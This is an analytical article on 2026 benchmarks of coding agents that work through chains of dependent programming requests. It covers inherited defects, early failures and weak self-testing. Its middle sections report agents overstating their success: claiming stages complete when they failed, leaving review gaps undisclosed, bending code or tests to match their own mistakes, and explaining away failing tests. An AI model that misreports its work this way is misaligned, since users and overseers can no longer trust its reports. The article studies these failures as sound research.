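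The timing of errors in Zhao and colleagues' study suggests that neither a long history nor accumulated mistakes can explain most failures on shorter programming tasks. The median failed run had 27 turns, but the error that decided the outcome came at a median of turn 7, when there was little history, and at an average of turn 11.9. If the chance of such an error were the same on every turn, an average of 11.9 would go with a median of about 8, so the timings give no sign that the error rate rises during a run. They don't rule out a rise, because they cover only failed runs and combine 89 different tasks.

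The most common cause of these decisive errors, at 31%, was an unchecked assumption. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder on turn 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. Nothing revealed the mistake until turn 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project's history and found that it was outside the project.

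## Multi-step SWE: chains of five to fifteen dependent requests

The product rule assumes that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, which seems doubtful in programming because each change builds on code that earlier changes have shaped. We can check this assumption with Multi-step SWE, which Zeng and colleagues released in November 2026, because its tasks are chains of dependent requests and each stage is graded separately. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its stages. If the stages were independent, it would complete a chain of average length (8.3 stages) about 1% of the time (0.568^8.3), but it completed the whole chain in 18.5% of its attempts.

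### A Lua interpreter in five versions

The 69 tasks contain 574 stages, an average of 8.3 each. Agents have two hours for most stages and three or four for the rest, so a whole task allows 10 to 60 hours. The tasks use the format in Harbor's *Multi-step tasks* (2026), in which an agent works through a series of requests in one environment, and each request has its own instructions and tests. Each stage starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one, including any mistakes. Failing a stage doesn't end the attempt, and the agent can fix mistakes later.

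In one task, the agent writes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for the scripting language Lua. It works in Java without internet access, first implementing Lua 5.1 and then each version up to 5.5. The fourth request is to make the program support Lua 5.4 "instead of the release it implements now".

In *The evolution of Lua, continued*, Ierusalimschy, de Figueiredo and Celes (2025) explain what they changed in the language up to version 5.4. The Lua 5.5 manual covers the latest version. The table lists a few of the changes.

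| Stage | Version | Some of the new work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lua 5.1 | The whole interpreter |
| 2 | Lua 5.2 | A new way to look up global variables; a "goto" statement |
| 3 | Lua 5.3 | Whole numbers as a separate type |
| 4 | Lua 5.4 | Variables that trigger a clean-up when they go out of use |
| 5 | Lua 5.5 | Explicit declarations of global variables |

An early decision can cause trouble at the third stage. Through version 5.2, Lua stored every number as floating-point, which is exact for whole numbers of up to 53 bits. An agent can write its first interpreter the same way and pass two stages. Lua 5.3 then adds 64-bit whole numbers, a change that Ierusalimschy and colleagues say had "far-reaching consequences". The agent has to revise arithmetic and printing throughout its code, including behaviour that was correct one stage earlier. For instance, the floating-point number 2.0 now prints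 as 2.0 instead of 2, according to the Lua 5.3 manual.

An agent could change only how numbers are printed and keep storing them all in floating point. Programs that use very large whole numbers would then give wrong answers in Lua 5.3, and in 5.4 and 5.5 too unless the agent later fixed the storage. An error like this, which an agent leaves in the code at one stage and builds on in later stages, is an inherited defect.

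### What counts as a pass

An agent passes a Lua stage only if its interpreter passes every check. The grader runs Lua's official tests along with other programs whose correct output comes from the standard interpreter. The agent's interpreter must refuse to run some of these programs, and the right answer can change between Lua versions. For example, Lua 5.5 rejects programs that assign a value to a loop's control variable, which 5.4 allowed (Fu, 2026, *Lua 5.5*, mailing-list post). Most graders also retest behaviour from earlier stages. An attempt solves the task only if it passes every stage.

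The Lua task is one of 20 version-upgrade tasks. Another 18 add the features that a real project introduced over successive releases, and 13 migrate an old application to newer technology, such as a website from Rails 4.0 to 8.1.

The remaining 18 are optimisation tasks, which use a different rule. The agent receives a real software library, such as the cryptography library BoringSSL, without its hand-tuned code for certain functions. The library still works but is slow, and at each stage the agent has to speed up another group of functions without changing their output. The score for a stage is

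r = c × v,

where c is 1 if the output is still correct and v is 1 if the speedup is greater than that of the reference solution. Otherwise they are 0. The speedup is a geometric mean, so two functions that run 2 and 8 times as fast count as a speedup of 4. The reference solution for BoringSSL's first stage is 24.7 times as fast as the slow code, and an agent that manages a factor of 20 gets nothing.

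Agents produced correct output in 94.3% of optimisation stages, and 88.2% of the failures came from correct code that was too slow. The success rate therefore depends a good deal on how fast the reference solutions are, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that faster ones may exist.

### More completed chains than the rule predicts

Each model attempted every task four times, for 276 attempts in all. The product-rule column below uses each task's actual length. This raises the prediction for Claude Opus 5.5 from about 1% to 2.1%, because a five-stage chain is much easier to finish than one of average length.

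| Model | Stages passed | Product rule predicts | Attempts solved | Tasks solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 2.1% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 0.9% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 0.3% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 0.2% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 0.2% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
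| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 0.02% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 0.01% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 0.001% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

The ranking at the top means little because Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 51 attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 on 49, and the models ran in several harnesses. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model.

The rule is wrong for every model, and most wrong for the weakest. Under the rule, Grok 4.7 would solve about one attempt in 100,000, but it solved four of 276. The results by family show that three of those four successes came from just four attempts at a single migration task, even though the model fails six out of seven stages.

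The predictions are bad partly because they multiply 56.8%, which includes stages that come after an earlier failure, and agents mostly fail those. As with the running totals, later failures don't change the share of perfect runs, so the number to multiply is how often an agent passes a stage after passing all the earlier ones. Claude Opus 5.5 would need a rate of about 82% to complete 18.5% of chains that average 8.3 stages.

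Zeng and colleagues report a similar figure for all nine models together. Agents passed 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. If stages were independent, these two rates would be the same.

### Do errors carry over, or are some tasks just harder?

Inherited defects are an obvious explanation for the gap between 70.2% and 14.1%. If the Lua 5.1 interpreter formats some strings wrongly and the agent never fixes the bug, it can fail all five stages because of that one bug. Most graders retest old behaviour, which makes this more likely.

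But the gap could also arise if no stage affected the next. Suppose agents pass 80% of stages in three-eighths of attempts and 8% in the rest, only because some tasks are easier and some models are better. An attempt that passes one stage is then probably in the group with the higher pass rate. With these invented figures, agents would pass 70% of stages after a pass and 16% after a failure, almost exactly what Zeng and colleagues found.

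The share of completed attempts gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. In that example, agents would complete about 7% of attempts, given the actual task lengths, and the nine models completed 8.7%. Suppose instead that all tasks and models are alike, and that an agent's chance of passing a stage depends only on whether it passed the previous one. If agents pass 41% of first stages, about their success rate early in the tasks, and then pass 70.2% of the time after each success, they would complete only about 4.5% of attempts. The dependence between stages therefore seems to last longer than one stage, as it would if some tasks were easier throughout, though a sound early design could also have a lasting effect.

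Repeated attempts confirm that the tasks vary a lot in difficulty. If every task were equally hard for Claude Opus 5.5, it would have solved 56% of them at least once in four attempts, but it solved 31.9%. If the same were true for each of the nine models, only two or three tasks would have gone unsolved by all of them, but 38 did.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026), on predicting failure early in a run, addresses the same difficulty. A program that recognises hard tasks can seem good at predicting which runs will fail, even if it can't tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Comparing attempts at the same task avoids this problem. Zeng and colleagues give enough detail to do this for one task, in which the agent writes a tool that processes Ethereum blockchain transactions and then updates it through 14 versions of Ethereum's rules.

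Between 13 and 16 of the 36 attempts passed each of the first seven stages. Only three passed the thirteenth and hardest stage, and those three also passed every other stage. If stages were independent, an attempt would have had about one chance in 30 million of passing all 14, so stages depend strongly on each other even within a single task. Differences between models probably account for some of this, because two of the three successful attempts were by Claude Opus 5.5 and the third was by GPT-6.1 Sol. Failure didn't always carry over to the next stage, since three other attempts failed the thirteenth stage and then passed the last one.

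Researchers could measure the harm from inherited defects by giving the agent correct code at the start of each stage. If an agent upgraded a correct Lua 5.3 interpreter to 5.4 much more often than it upgraded its own, defects in its earlier work would explain the difference. If it succeeded no more often, the fourth stage would simply be hard. Zeng and colleagues list this comparison as future work, so their results can't separate accumulated error from the difficulty of the stages. Two other benchmarks, SWE-Maintain and ChainSWE, include paired tests of this kind.

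### Most attempts go wrong early

Most attempts fail near the start of the chain. If small risks were adding up over its length, failures would be spread along it. Zeng and colleagues divided each task into fifths and measured how many attempts had passed every stage so far.

| | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.7% | 19.2% |
| All nine models | 34.9% | 9.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.1% | 1.4% |

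If the failure rate were constant, about 71% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts would have passed every stage in the first fifth. Across all models, roughly 70% of the attempts that ever failed a stage had first failed by then.

This is partly the mixture effect again, since attempts at the hardest tasks drop out first. The first stage is also often the largest. In the 34 tasks that start without working software, the agent has to build a complete system before it can extend it. The reference solution for the first stage is 42,000 lines of Java for the Redis database server and about 37,000 lines of C for the PHP interpreter. Later stages involve less new code, though agents still spent a median of 45 minutes on each.

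The four families fit this explanation better than one based on the number of stages.

| Family | Average stages | Attempts solved, all models | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 6.3 | 15.0% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Migration | 8.5 | 13.9% | 19.2% | 5.8% |
| Feature implementation | 10.8 | 5.1% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Version upgrade | 7.8 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 1.3% |

Agents solved version upgrades about a fifth as often as migrations, even though upgrades have fewer stages. The migration and optimisation tasks all begin with working software, whereas all the version upgrades and most of the feature tasks begin with an empty or nearly empty folder, so the agent depends on its own code from the second stage on. This is consistent with inherited defects causing much of the gap. But writing an interpreter that passes an official test suite may also be harder than moving a website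 to a new version of Rails, and without the missing comparison it is hard to say which matters more.

### Stopping with time to spare

Agents rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed stages came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed stage used 24% to 37% of the available time, leaving at least 77 minutes unused. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro were the exceptions, running out of time in 39% and 24% of their failed stages, respectively.

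To see why agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 2,157 final reports. They withheld which model had written each report and whether the stage had passed. The table covers the failed stages.

| How the agent ended a failed stage | Share |
|---|---|
| Reported that the work was complete and named no shortcoming | 52% |
| Named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway | 26% |
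| Gave the time limit as a reason | 3% |
| Left no final report | 19% |

The agents in the second row had a median of 66 minutes left.

An agent's report that it has completed a stage is weak evidence that the stage succeeded. When agents reported completion without naming a shortcoming, the stage had still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all stages. When they made no such report, about 77% had failed. Some models' reports are more useful than others. When Claude Opus 5.5 made such a report, the failure rate was 26%, compared with 43% overall, while for Grok 4.7 it was 82%, compared with 86% overall.

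Not all of these reports are dishonest. An agent may believe it has finished because its own tests all pass, even though the hidden tests cover something it never considered. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a claim must contradict the agent's own records or go beyond what they support. Of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, 37% contained at least one such claim.

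Yang and colleagues also studied 339 false or unsupported claims from cases where the agent backed down after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent said it had fixed a database's missing tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code was discarding every command that should have created a table. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out such a problem.

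In other experiments, agents had plain evidence that the work was incomplete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap.

Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. All nine reports that did conflict with the records had claimed completion. The sample is small, but it suggests that a developer can usually believe an agent that says something is missing.

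It is unclear whether agents would succeed more often if they worked longer. When a model passed a stage of Multi-step SWE in some sessions and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. On shorter tasks, agents often continue after the work is done. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that in successful runs, a median of 35% to 60% of the turns came after the first correct version of the code. The agents spent most of those turns checking and exploring, but their later edits sometimes broke the fix. Agents appear to be poor at judging whether their code is right, which can make them stop too late as well as too soon.

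### Tests that repeat the mistake

Agents on Multi-step SWE typically stopped once the sample tests and their own tests passed. But an agent that misreads a specification is likely to repeat the mistake in its tests, which then pass even though the code is wrong.

While building a mail server, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test for the command that moves messages between folders in IMAP, the standard that mail programs use to manage messages on a server. The test gave the command's arguments in the wrong order. When the agent's code failed the test, it changed the code to match, although a document in its working folder gave the correct order.

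Claude Fable 5.1 made a less obvious mistake in a program that lays out web pages. The program got the size of floats (boxes that text flows around) wrong but passed every sample test. Only two of the sample tests involved floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. The agent had no test of its own that revealed the error.

Successful and failed attempts at the same stages differed mainly in what the agents checked their work against. In a task on encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 found an independent conformance test suite, got it running and fixed the bugs it revealed. Gemini 4 Argon tested its version only against OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and failed. In two attempts at a migration task, the agent made the same unnecessary upgrade to a component, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In one, the agent compared the result with the original application,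 saw the difference and undid the upgrade. In the other, GPT-6 Astra left the upgrade in and failed.

For the Lua task, a comparable check would be the manual's own examples or the official tests, which the agent receives at the first stage. Tests that the agent wrote for an earlier version are less reliable because some of them should fail after a correct upgrade, such as a second-stage test that expects 2.0 to print as 2.

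Sometimes the agent had evidence of a defect. Zeng and colleagues give examples of this but don't count how often it happened, whereas FeatureArc measures how often agents notice their own errors. In one example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was extending PDAL, a library for processing three-dimensional scans, and saw its code return "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It accepted the result because the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

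## FeatureArc: whether agents notice and repair their own errors

The product rule assumes that agents never repair an error. On FeatureArc, a benchmark that researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong published in October 2026, this is nearly true. Agents extend a software feature through several stages, and nobody tells them when a stage has failed. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 (2.7%) ended with a working feature. In most cases the agent never noticed the error, so it didn't try to fix it.

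### One feature in three stages

*FeatureArc* contains 73 features, each with 2 to 10 stages, for a total of 263 stages. The features come from the histories of 53 open-source projects in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust. The developers' own changes have a median length of 426 lines per stage, not counting tests.

In one task, the first stage adds a function called `app.run()`, which starts a run and returns its identifier. The second adds `app.runAndWait()`, which calls `app.run()` and waits for the run to finish. The third lets runs take files as input and adds `files.upload()`.

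For each stage, the agent receives a description of the new behaviour and the exact names, inputs and error messages that the code must use. It has four hours, and it keeps its conversation from one stage to the next. Hidden tests grade every stage, but the agent doesn't see the result, and the next stage starts from whatever code it left. After the last stage, a separate set of hidden tests checks the whole feature.

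In FeatureArc, the user says nothing after a failed stage, so the agent has to find its own errors. Tencent's earlier internal tests covered three situations where the user gives more help, by explaining the fix, pointing out the wrong behaviour or just saying that the stage failed.

Ten agents attempted every feature, for 730 runs in all. The table shows five of them.

| Agent | First stage passed | Whole feature passed | Earlier error missed, in stages after a failure |
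|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% | 95.6% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 34.2% | 90.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.3% | 26.0% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% | 96.6% |
| All ten agents | 62.7% | 28.5% | 94.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads because it makes fewer errors. It is no better than the others at noticing the ones it makes.

Hunyuan 4 Preview, in third place, is Tencent's own model. Tencent launched the full version, Hy4, on 4 November, according to Exame's *Tencent lança Hy4* (2026), so the company had a commercial interest in the result. The ranking is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for Hunyuan's whole-feature score (23.3% to 45.2%) includes the scores of five other agents.

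### Why the longest features almost always fail

Agents passed 62.7% of first stages. Agents that had passed every stage so far passed the next one 70.1% of the time. At these rates, they would complete 44% of two-stage features (0.627 × 0.701), and they completed 44.4%. They would also complete about 15% of five-stage features (0.627 × 0.701⁴), but they completed only 1.5% of features with five or more stages.

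Some of those features have more than five stages, which lowers the prediction a little. The table includes this adjustment. The middle row follows from the published totals.

| Stages | Features | Product rule predicts | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 44% | 44.4% |
| 3 or 4 | 44 | 26% | 31% |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | about 11% | 1.5% |

In runs that were still on track, agents passed between 66.6% and 77.7% of the attempts at each stage after the first, with no downward trend. A rising error rate therefore does not explain the last row. Longer instructions made a modest difference. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 75.0% of these later stages when the specifications so far totalled 1,500 to 2,999 words, and in 68.6% when they totalled at least 8,000. If the pass rate were 6.4 points lower at every later stage, agents would still complete about 7% of six-stage features.

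The longest features may be harder at every stage, including the first. They average six stages, and an agent that passed each stage half the time would complete 1.6% of six-stage features, almost exactly the observed rate. This is compatible with the steady pass rate among runs on track, because only about 16 of the 130 runs on the longest features would reach the fourth stage without a failure, and runs on four-stage features would outnumber them.

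But difficulty doesn't rise steadily with length, since agents did better than predicted on features with three or four stages. The last group contains just 13 features, and Grok 4.7 achieved both successes, so a few unusually hard features could account for much of the shortfall. Comparing pass rates at the first stage would help test this. An agent at that stage doesn't know how many more will follow, so a lower pass rate on the long features would mean they are harder from the start.

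Chains of equal length avoid this problem. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests each, from 140 Python projects. For every model, a constant failure rate predicted the share of chains with no failures to within three percentage points. For Claude Opus 5.5, the prediction was 56.8% and the result was 55.7%. The failure rate was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five. Chains on harder projects drop out early, which should have made the rate appear to fall, so the risk within a given chain may have risen somewhat.

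The product rule works less well for the final code on BOBA because agents repaired some errors. Depending on the model, the share of chains that ended with working code was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the share with no failures. On FeatureArc, the 14 recoveries added only two points.

### From the first error to the last stage

Suppose an agent's `app.run()` returns the whole run record instead of just the identifier, and the agent's test passes because it expects the record. In the second stage, `app.runAndWait()` needs the identifier to find out when the run has finished, so the mistake in `app.run()` can make it fail. Unless the agent corrects `app.run()`, the defect is still there in the third stage, when the agent adds file input.

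Most runs on FeatureArc went wrong early, like this one. In 36.2% of all runs, the agent failed the first stage and never recovered, and in another 20.7% it first failed at the second stage. Only 13.2% first failed after the second stage and never recovered.

Agents passed the hidden tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage and 22.6% of the time if they had failed it. Multi-step SWE found a similar gap, but that gap could exist only because some tasks are harder throughout. FeatureArc also compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. Those that had passed the previous stage succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for those that had failed it, so task difficulty explains little of the gap. The agents that had passed may have been more capable, but the gap also appears in each agent's own results.

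The researchers had three language models read the run records to find out why later stages failed. Inherited defects contributed to 72.9% of the failures and were the sole cause of 47.1%.

The same models judged whether agents noticed their earlier errors. In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the error. It noticed in only 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of those. Agents also worked in much the same way whether or not the previous stage had failed. Nine of the ten agents made slightly more tool calls after a failure, with medians 4% to 18% higher. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its calls on testing whether or not the previous stage had failed.

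One of the three judges was Hunyuan 4 Preview, so Tencent's model helped to assess its own runs. The paper's first author labelled a sample of stages without seeing the judges' answers, and agreed with the majority of the judges on awareness in 56 of 60 stages and on inheritance in all 90 where the label applied. Even if the agent had noticed its error in every case of disagreement, and the sample were typical, agents would still have missed about 88% of their errors. Hunyuan's slightly better figure of 90.2% deserves more caution.

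Some of the errors should have been easy to find. In 18.1% of the stages that failed their tests of new behaviour, the hidden tests didn't compile with the agent's code. In most of these cases, the code lacked a required name, used a wrong type or declared something twice. About three quarters of the missing names appeared in a specification the agent had already received.

Duan and colleagues found that agents operating websites and desktop programs repair about half of their errors. This may be because those errors are easier to see than errors in code. In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and noticed the mistake on the next step. When a function returns the wrong kind of value, there may be no sign of a problem until other code uses it.

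### How often agents break working code

Agents on FeatureArc also sometimes broke a stage they had already passed while working on a later one, but this was uncommon. Among runs in which every stage passed the tests of its new behaviour at the time, 7.3% failed the tests of the whole feature's new behaviour at the end. Among runs in which the finished feature worked, the agent had broken other parts of the project in only 3.3%. By comparison, inherited defects caused or contributed to at least one later failure in 52.9% of all runs.

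Breakage makes up a larger share of first failures on BOBA than on FeatureArc, mainly because BOBA's agents fail far fewer requests for other reasons. In 44% of BOBA's failed chains, the first failure included damage to something that had worked before. But agents broke working behaviour in about 2.5% of all BOBA requests. At that rate, an agent would break something in about 6% of FeatureArc's features, which have an average of 2.6 stages after the first. The two benchmarks' results therefore differ less than the shares of first failures suggest.

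Another difference is that BOBA starts a new conversation for every request, so the agent doesn't remember its earlier work. In one chain, GPT-5.6 was working on cleo, a library for building command-line programs, and added functions that could each register a command on their own. The next request was to make the functions work together. The agent wondered whether it should preserve their existing behaviour and checked the project's history. It found that the latest commit had only just added them, didn't recognise that commit as its own, and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to protect. It then rewrote the functions so that two of them no longer worked alone.

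### What a passing self-test is worth

Agents on FeatureArc ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of the stages that agents ended with one of their own tests failing and 50.4% of all stages.

The result of the previous stage predicts whether a stage will pass the hidden tests much better than a passing self-test does. Among stages that followed a passed stage, those that ended with passing self-tests passed the hidden tests 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the whole group. Among stages that followed a failed stage, the figures were 24.5% and 22.6%. Once the previous result is known, a passing self-test adds almost no information.

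BOBA's results are similar. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

Testing can still help. Agents run tests while they work and fix the errors the tests reveal, so the errors that remain at the end are mostly ones their tests can't detect.

The judges found that the agents' tests covered every acceptance criterion in 68.4% of FeatureArc's stages. In those stages, the agents passed the hidden tests of new behaviour only 54.9% of the time, though this was higher than the 42.1% when they tested only some criteria.

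An agent's tests can cover the right requirement but expect the wrong result. In 239 stages, the agent started with no earlier failures, tested every criterion and finished with its tests passing, but the hidden tests of new behaviour failed. Faulty logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures. To check whether the hidden tests were unfair, the first author examined the first failed expectation in each of 60 sampled failures. The specifications stated 34 of these expectations outright, and the other 26 followed from the specifications or the original code.

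Other studies describe the same weakness. *VerifierBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that check other solutions, calls it "confirmatory self-testing". One such program, written by Qwen3.7 Plus, treated a missing optional argument as empty, although the documentation gave a default value. The agent's tests never exposed the error because all its examples of correct solutions supplied the argument. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions in finite element analysis, a method for simulating physical structures. In 28.5% of them, the code and the agent's reference calculations shared an error or an unchecked assumption.

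On single repairs, the reliability of a passing self-test depends somewhat on which tests the agent runs. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at the first passing self-test in 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B. The agent's change was correct 72% of the time when the agent had run the file or module the hidden tests belong to, and 60% of the time when it had run other tests from the project.

Asking agents for more tests may not help. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote new test files for 97.6%. The files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them, and a printed value reveals an error only if the agent knows what the value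 should be.

The researchers then told four of the models to write more or fewer test files. The number of tasks each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, which could be due to chance. Many runs didn't follow the instruction, though, and the agents could still use the project's existing tests.

### Failing tests that agents explain away

FeatureArc's agents ended 367 stages with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them (87.5%) the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an existing problem. It had checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of the 321. Many of the explanations may still have been right, since 45.2% of stages with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests of new behaviour.

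Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 failed requests on BOBA that agents had submitted as complete. In at least 43 of them, a test that later failed in grading had already appeared in the agent's output, and its last mention there still showed it failing.

An agent can check the starting code and still make the wrong decision, as happened in one of BOBA's chains. As requested, Claude Fable 5 had changed the Python library lkml to leave out a colon when writing a named item. Two of the project's tests still expected the colon because their updated versions were hidden. Two requests later, in a new conversation, the agent saw these tests fail and confirmed that they had failed before it started. It then put the colon back "so all tests pass", undoing its own correct change. It fixed this three requests later.

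### Telling an agent that it failed

To test whether agents would find more of their errors if asked to look, Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished implementations, half of them wrong, without being told who wrote them. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

Agents did better when they were told that something was wrong. In another experiment, after a failed request, five models received a message saying only that verification had failed. With one attempt at a fix, they repaired 29% to 45% of the failures. When the message also named the failing tests, the repair rates of GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 rose from about 30% to about 46%. Repeating the basic message for eight rounds raised the two models' rates to between 54% and 59%, with little gain after the fourth round.

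FeatureArc's agents repaired 68% of the errors they noticed on their own. Those errors may have been easier to fix, and an agent that notices an error usually has some idea of what is wrong.

Sending the message after every failed request raised the average share of completed chains on BOBA from 51% to 59%. The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which an agent broke working behaviour. False alarms did little direct harm. When two of the models were told that correct work had failed, their code still passed about 98% of the time after they tried to repair it.

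The repair formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of how much detection could matter on FeatureArc. Agents noticed an earlier error in about 5% of the stages after a failure and fixed 68% of the errors they noticed. If they had made these repairs before starting the next stage, a later stage's success rate would rise only from 70.1% to about 71%. If an outside check caught every failure and agents repaired 30% to 45% of them in time, the predicted success rate for a five-stage feature would rise from 15% to between 29% and 39%. With a repair rate of 68%, it would reach 59%. These predictions are probably too high for the longest features, where the product rule already predicts far more successes than agents achieved.

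## SWE-Maintain and ChainSWE: the cost of building on the agent's own code

On *FeatureArc*, agents did much worse after a failed stage than after a passed one, but that gap doesn't measure exactly how much harm the earlier errors did. A cleaner test is to give the same agent the same task twice, starting once from the project developers' code and once from the code the agent left after earlier tasks. Apart from chance, any difference in results then comes from the starting code.

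Two benchmarks from 2026 use this paired design, and in both, agents did worse when they built on their own code. In ChainSWE, published in July, success per bug fell from 58.9% to 36.5%. In SWE-Maintain, published in October, agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks, or 14.0 points fewer when the tests of all earlier tasks also had to pass. The loss in SWE-Maintain disappeared when the agent's earlier code passed its tests, which suggests that uncorrected errors cause most of the harm and untidy code causes little.

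### A mistake that the agent copied

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain with an example from python-unidiff, a library that reads diffs (text listing the changes between two versions of a file). The first request is for a function that reads a diff from a string. The developers used `StringIO`, which makes a string behave like an open file. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek V4 Flash, used `splitlines()`, which drops the line endings. Given the text `a\nb\n`, where `\n` is a line ending, `StringIO` produces the lines `a\n` and `b\n`, while `splitlines()` produces `a` and `b`. The hidden tests failed, but the agent didn't see the result.

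The second request is to let the library's main constructor accept strings as well. Starting from the developers' code, the agent used `StringIO` and passed, so it was able to do the task. Starting from its own code, it found its earlier line-splitting, reused it in the constructor and failed for the same reason as before.

SWE-Maintain contains 100 chains of three requests from 50 Python projects. Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, each with two models, producing 1,996 pairs of attempts at the second and third requests. Every attempt starts a new conversation, so only the code carries over from one request to the next.

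The agents made each attempt only once, so luck can decide which attempt in a pair does better. Both attempts at the first request start from identical code, so the gap between their averages on that request shows how much luck matters. The runs that went on to use the agent's own code scored 1.8 points higher on it, so chance doesn't explain why they later did worse.

### Success falls from the second bug onwards

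*ChainSWE* has 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains. All but three chains contain three bugs, and the developers' fixes within a chain overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted every chain in three modes. In the baseline, the agent starts work on each bug with the developers' fixes for all earlier bugs in place. In the other two modes, it continues from its own code, either in a new conversation or with the full history of its earlier work.

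The table averages the results over the seven models. The columns for single bugs cover the three-bug chains, and the last column covers all 100.

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug | Whole chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' code | 55% | 63% | 65% | 20% |
| Agent's code, new conversation | 56% | 35% | 22% | 17% |
| Agent's code, same conversation | 55% | 35% | 23% | 17% |

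Agents starting from the developers' code fixed more of the later bugs than of the first bugs, so the later bugs are no harder. An agent's success rate falls only after it has begun to build on its own code.

Keeping the conversation history raised overall success only from 36.5% to 36.9%, since a longer memory doesn't remove defects from the code. GPT-5.5 was the exception, fixing 37.8% of third bugs with its history and 28.2% without it. Success fell by a third relative to the baseline when the agent kept everything it had read and written while fixing a bug, and by 40% when a model summarised the older parts to save space.

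The share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug hardly changed. An agent completes a chain only if its code passes the tests at each bug, so in these runs it never builds on its own code that failed the tests.

The product rule predicts the baseline almost exactly. With a 58.9% chance of fixing each bug and an average of 3.04 bugs per chain, agents should complete 20.0% of the chains, which matches the actual rate. When agents build on their own code, the rule underestimates completion, predicting about 5% instead of the actual 17%, because failures cluster in chains where something has already gone wrong. The agent probably went on to fix the third bug in fewer than a tenth of those chains.

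### Edits that go too far and edits that stop too soon

ChainSWE attributes the losses to two kinds of faulty edit. One is overshooting, where an agent changes files that the developers didn't change in their fix. In a chain from amaranth, a Python toolkit for designing digital hardware, the developers fixed the first bug by changing four files. The agent also rewrote three unrelated files. The next bug involved two of those three files, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

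An agent undershoots when it leaves out part of the fix. In MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the developers changed five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. When it later made the right change for another bug, a test still failed because the supporting changes in the other three files were missing. In an extreme case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a script that reproduced a bug in the dataclasses-jsonschema library, then went on to the next bug without changing the library, so the first bug was still there.

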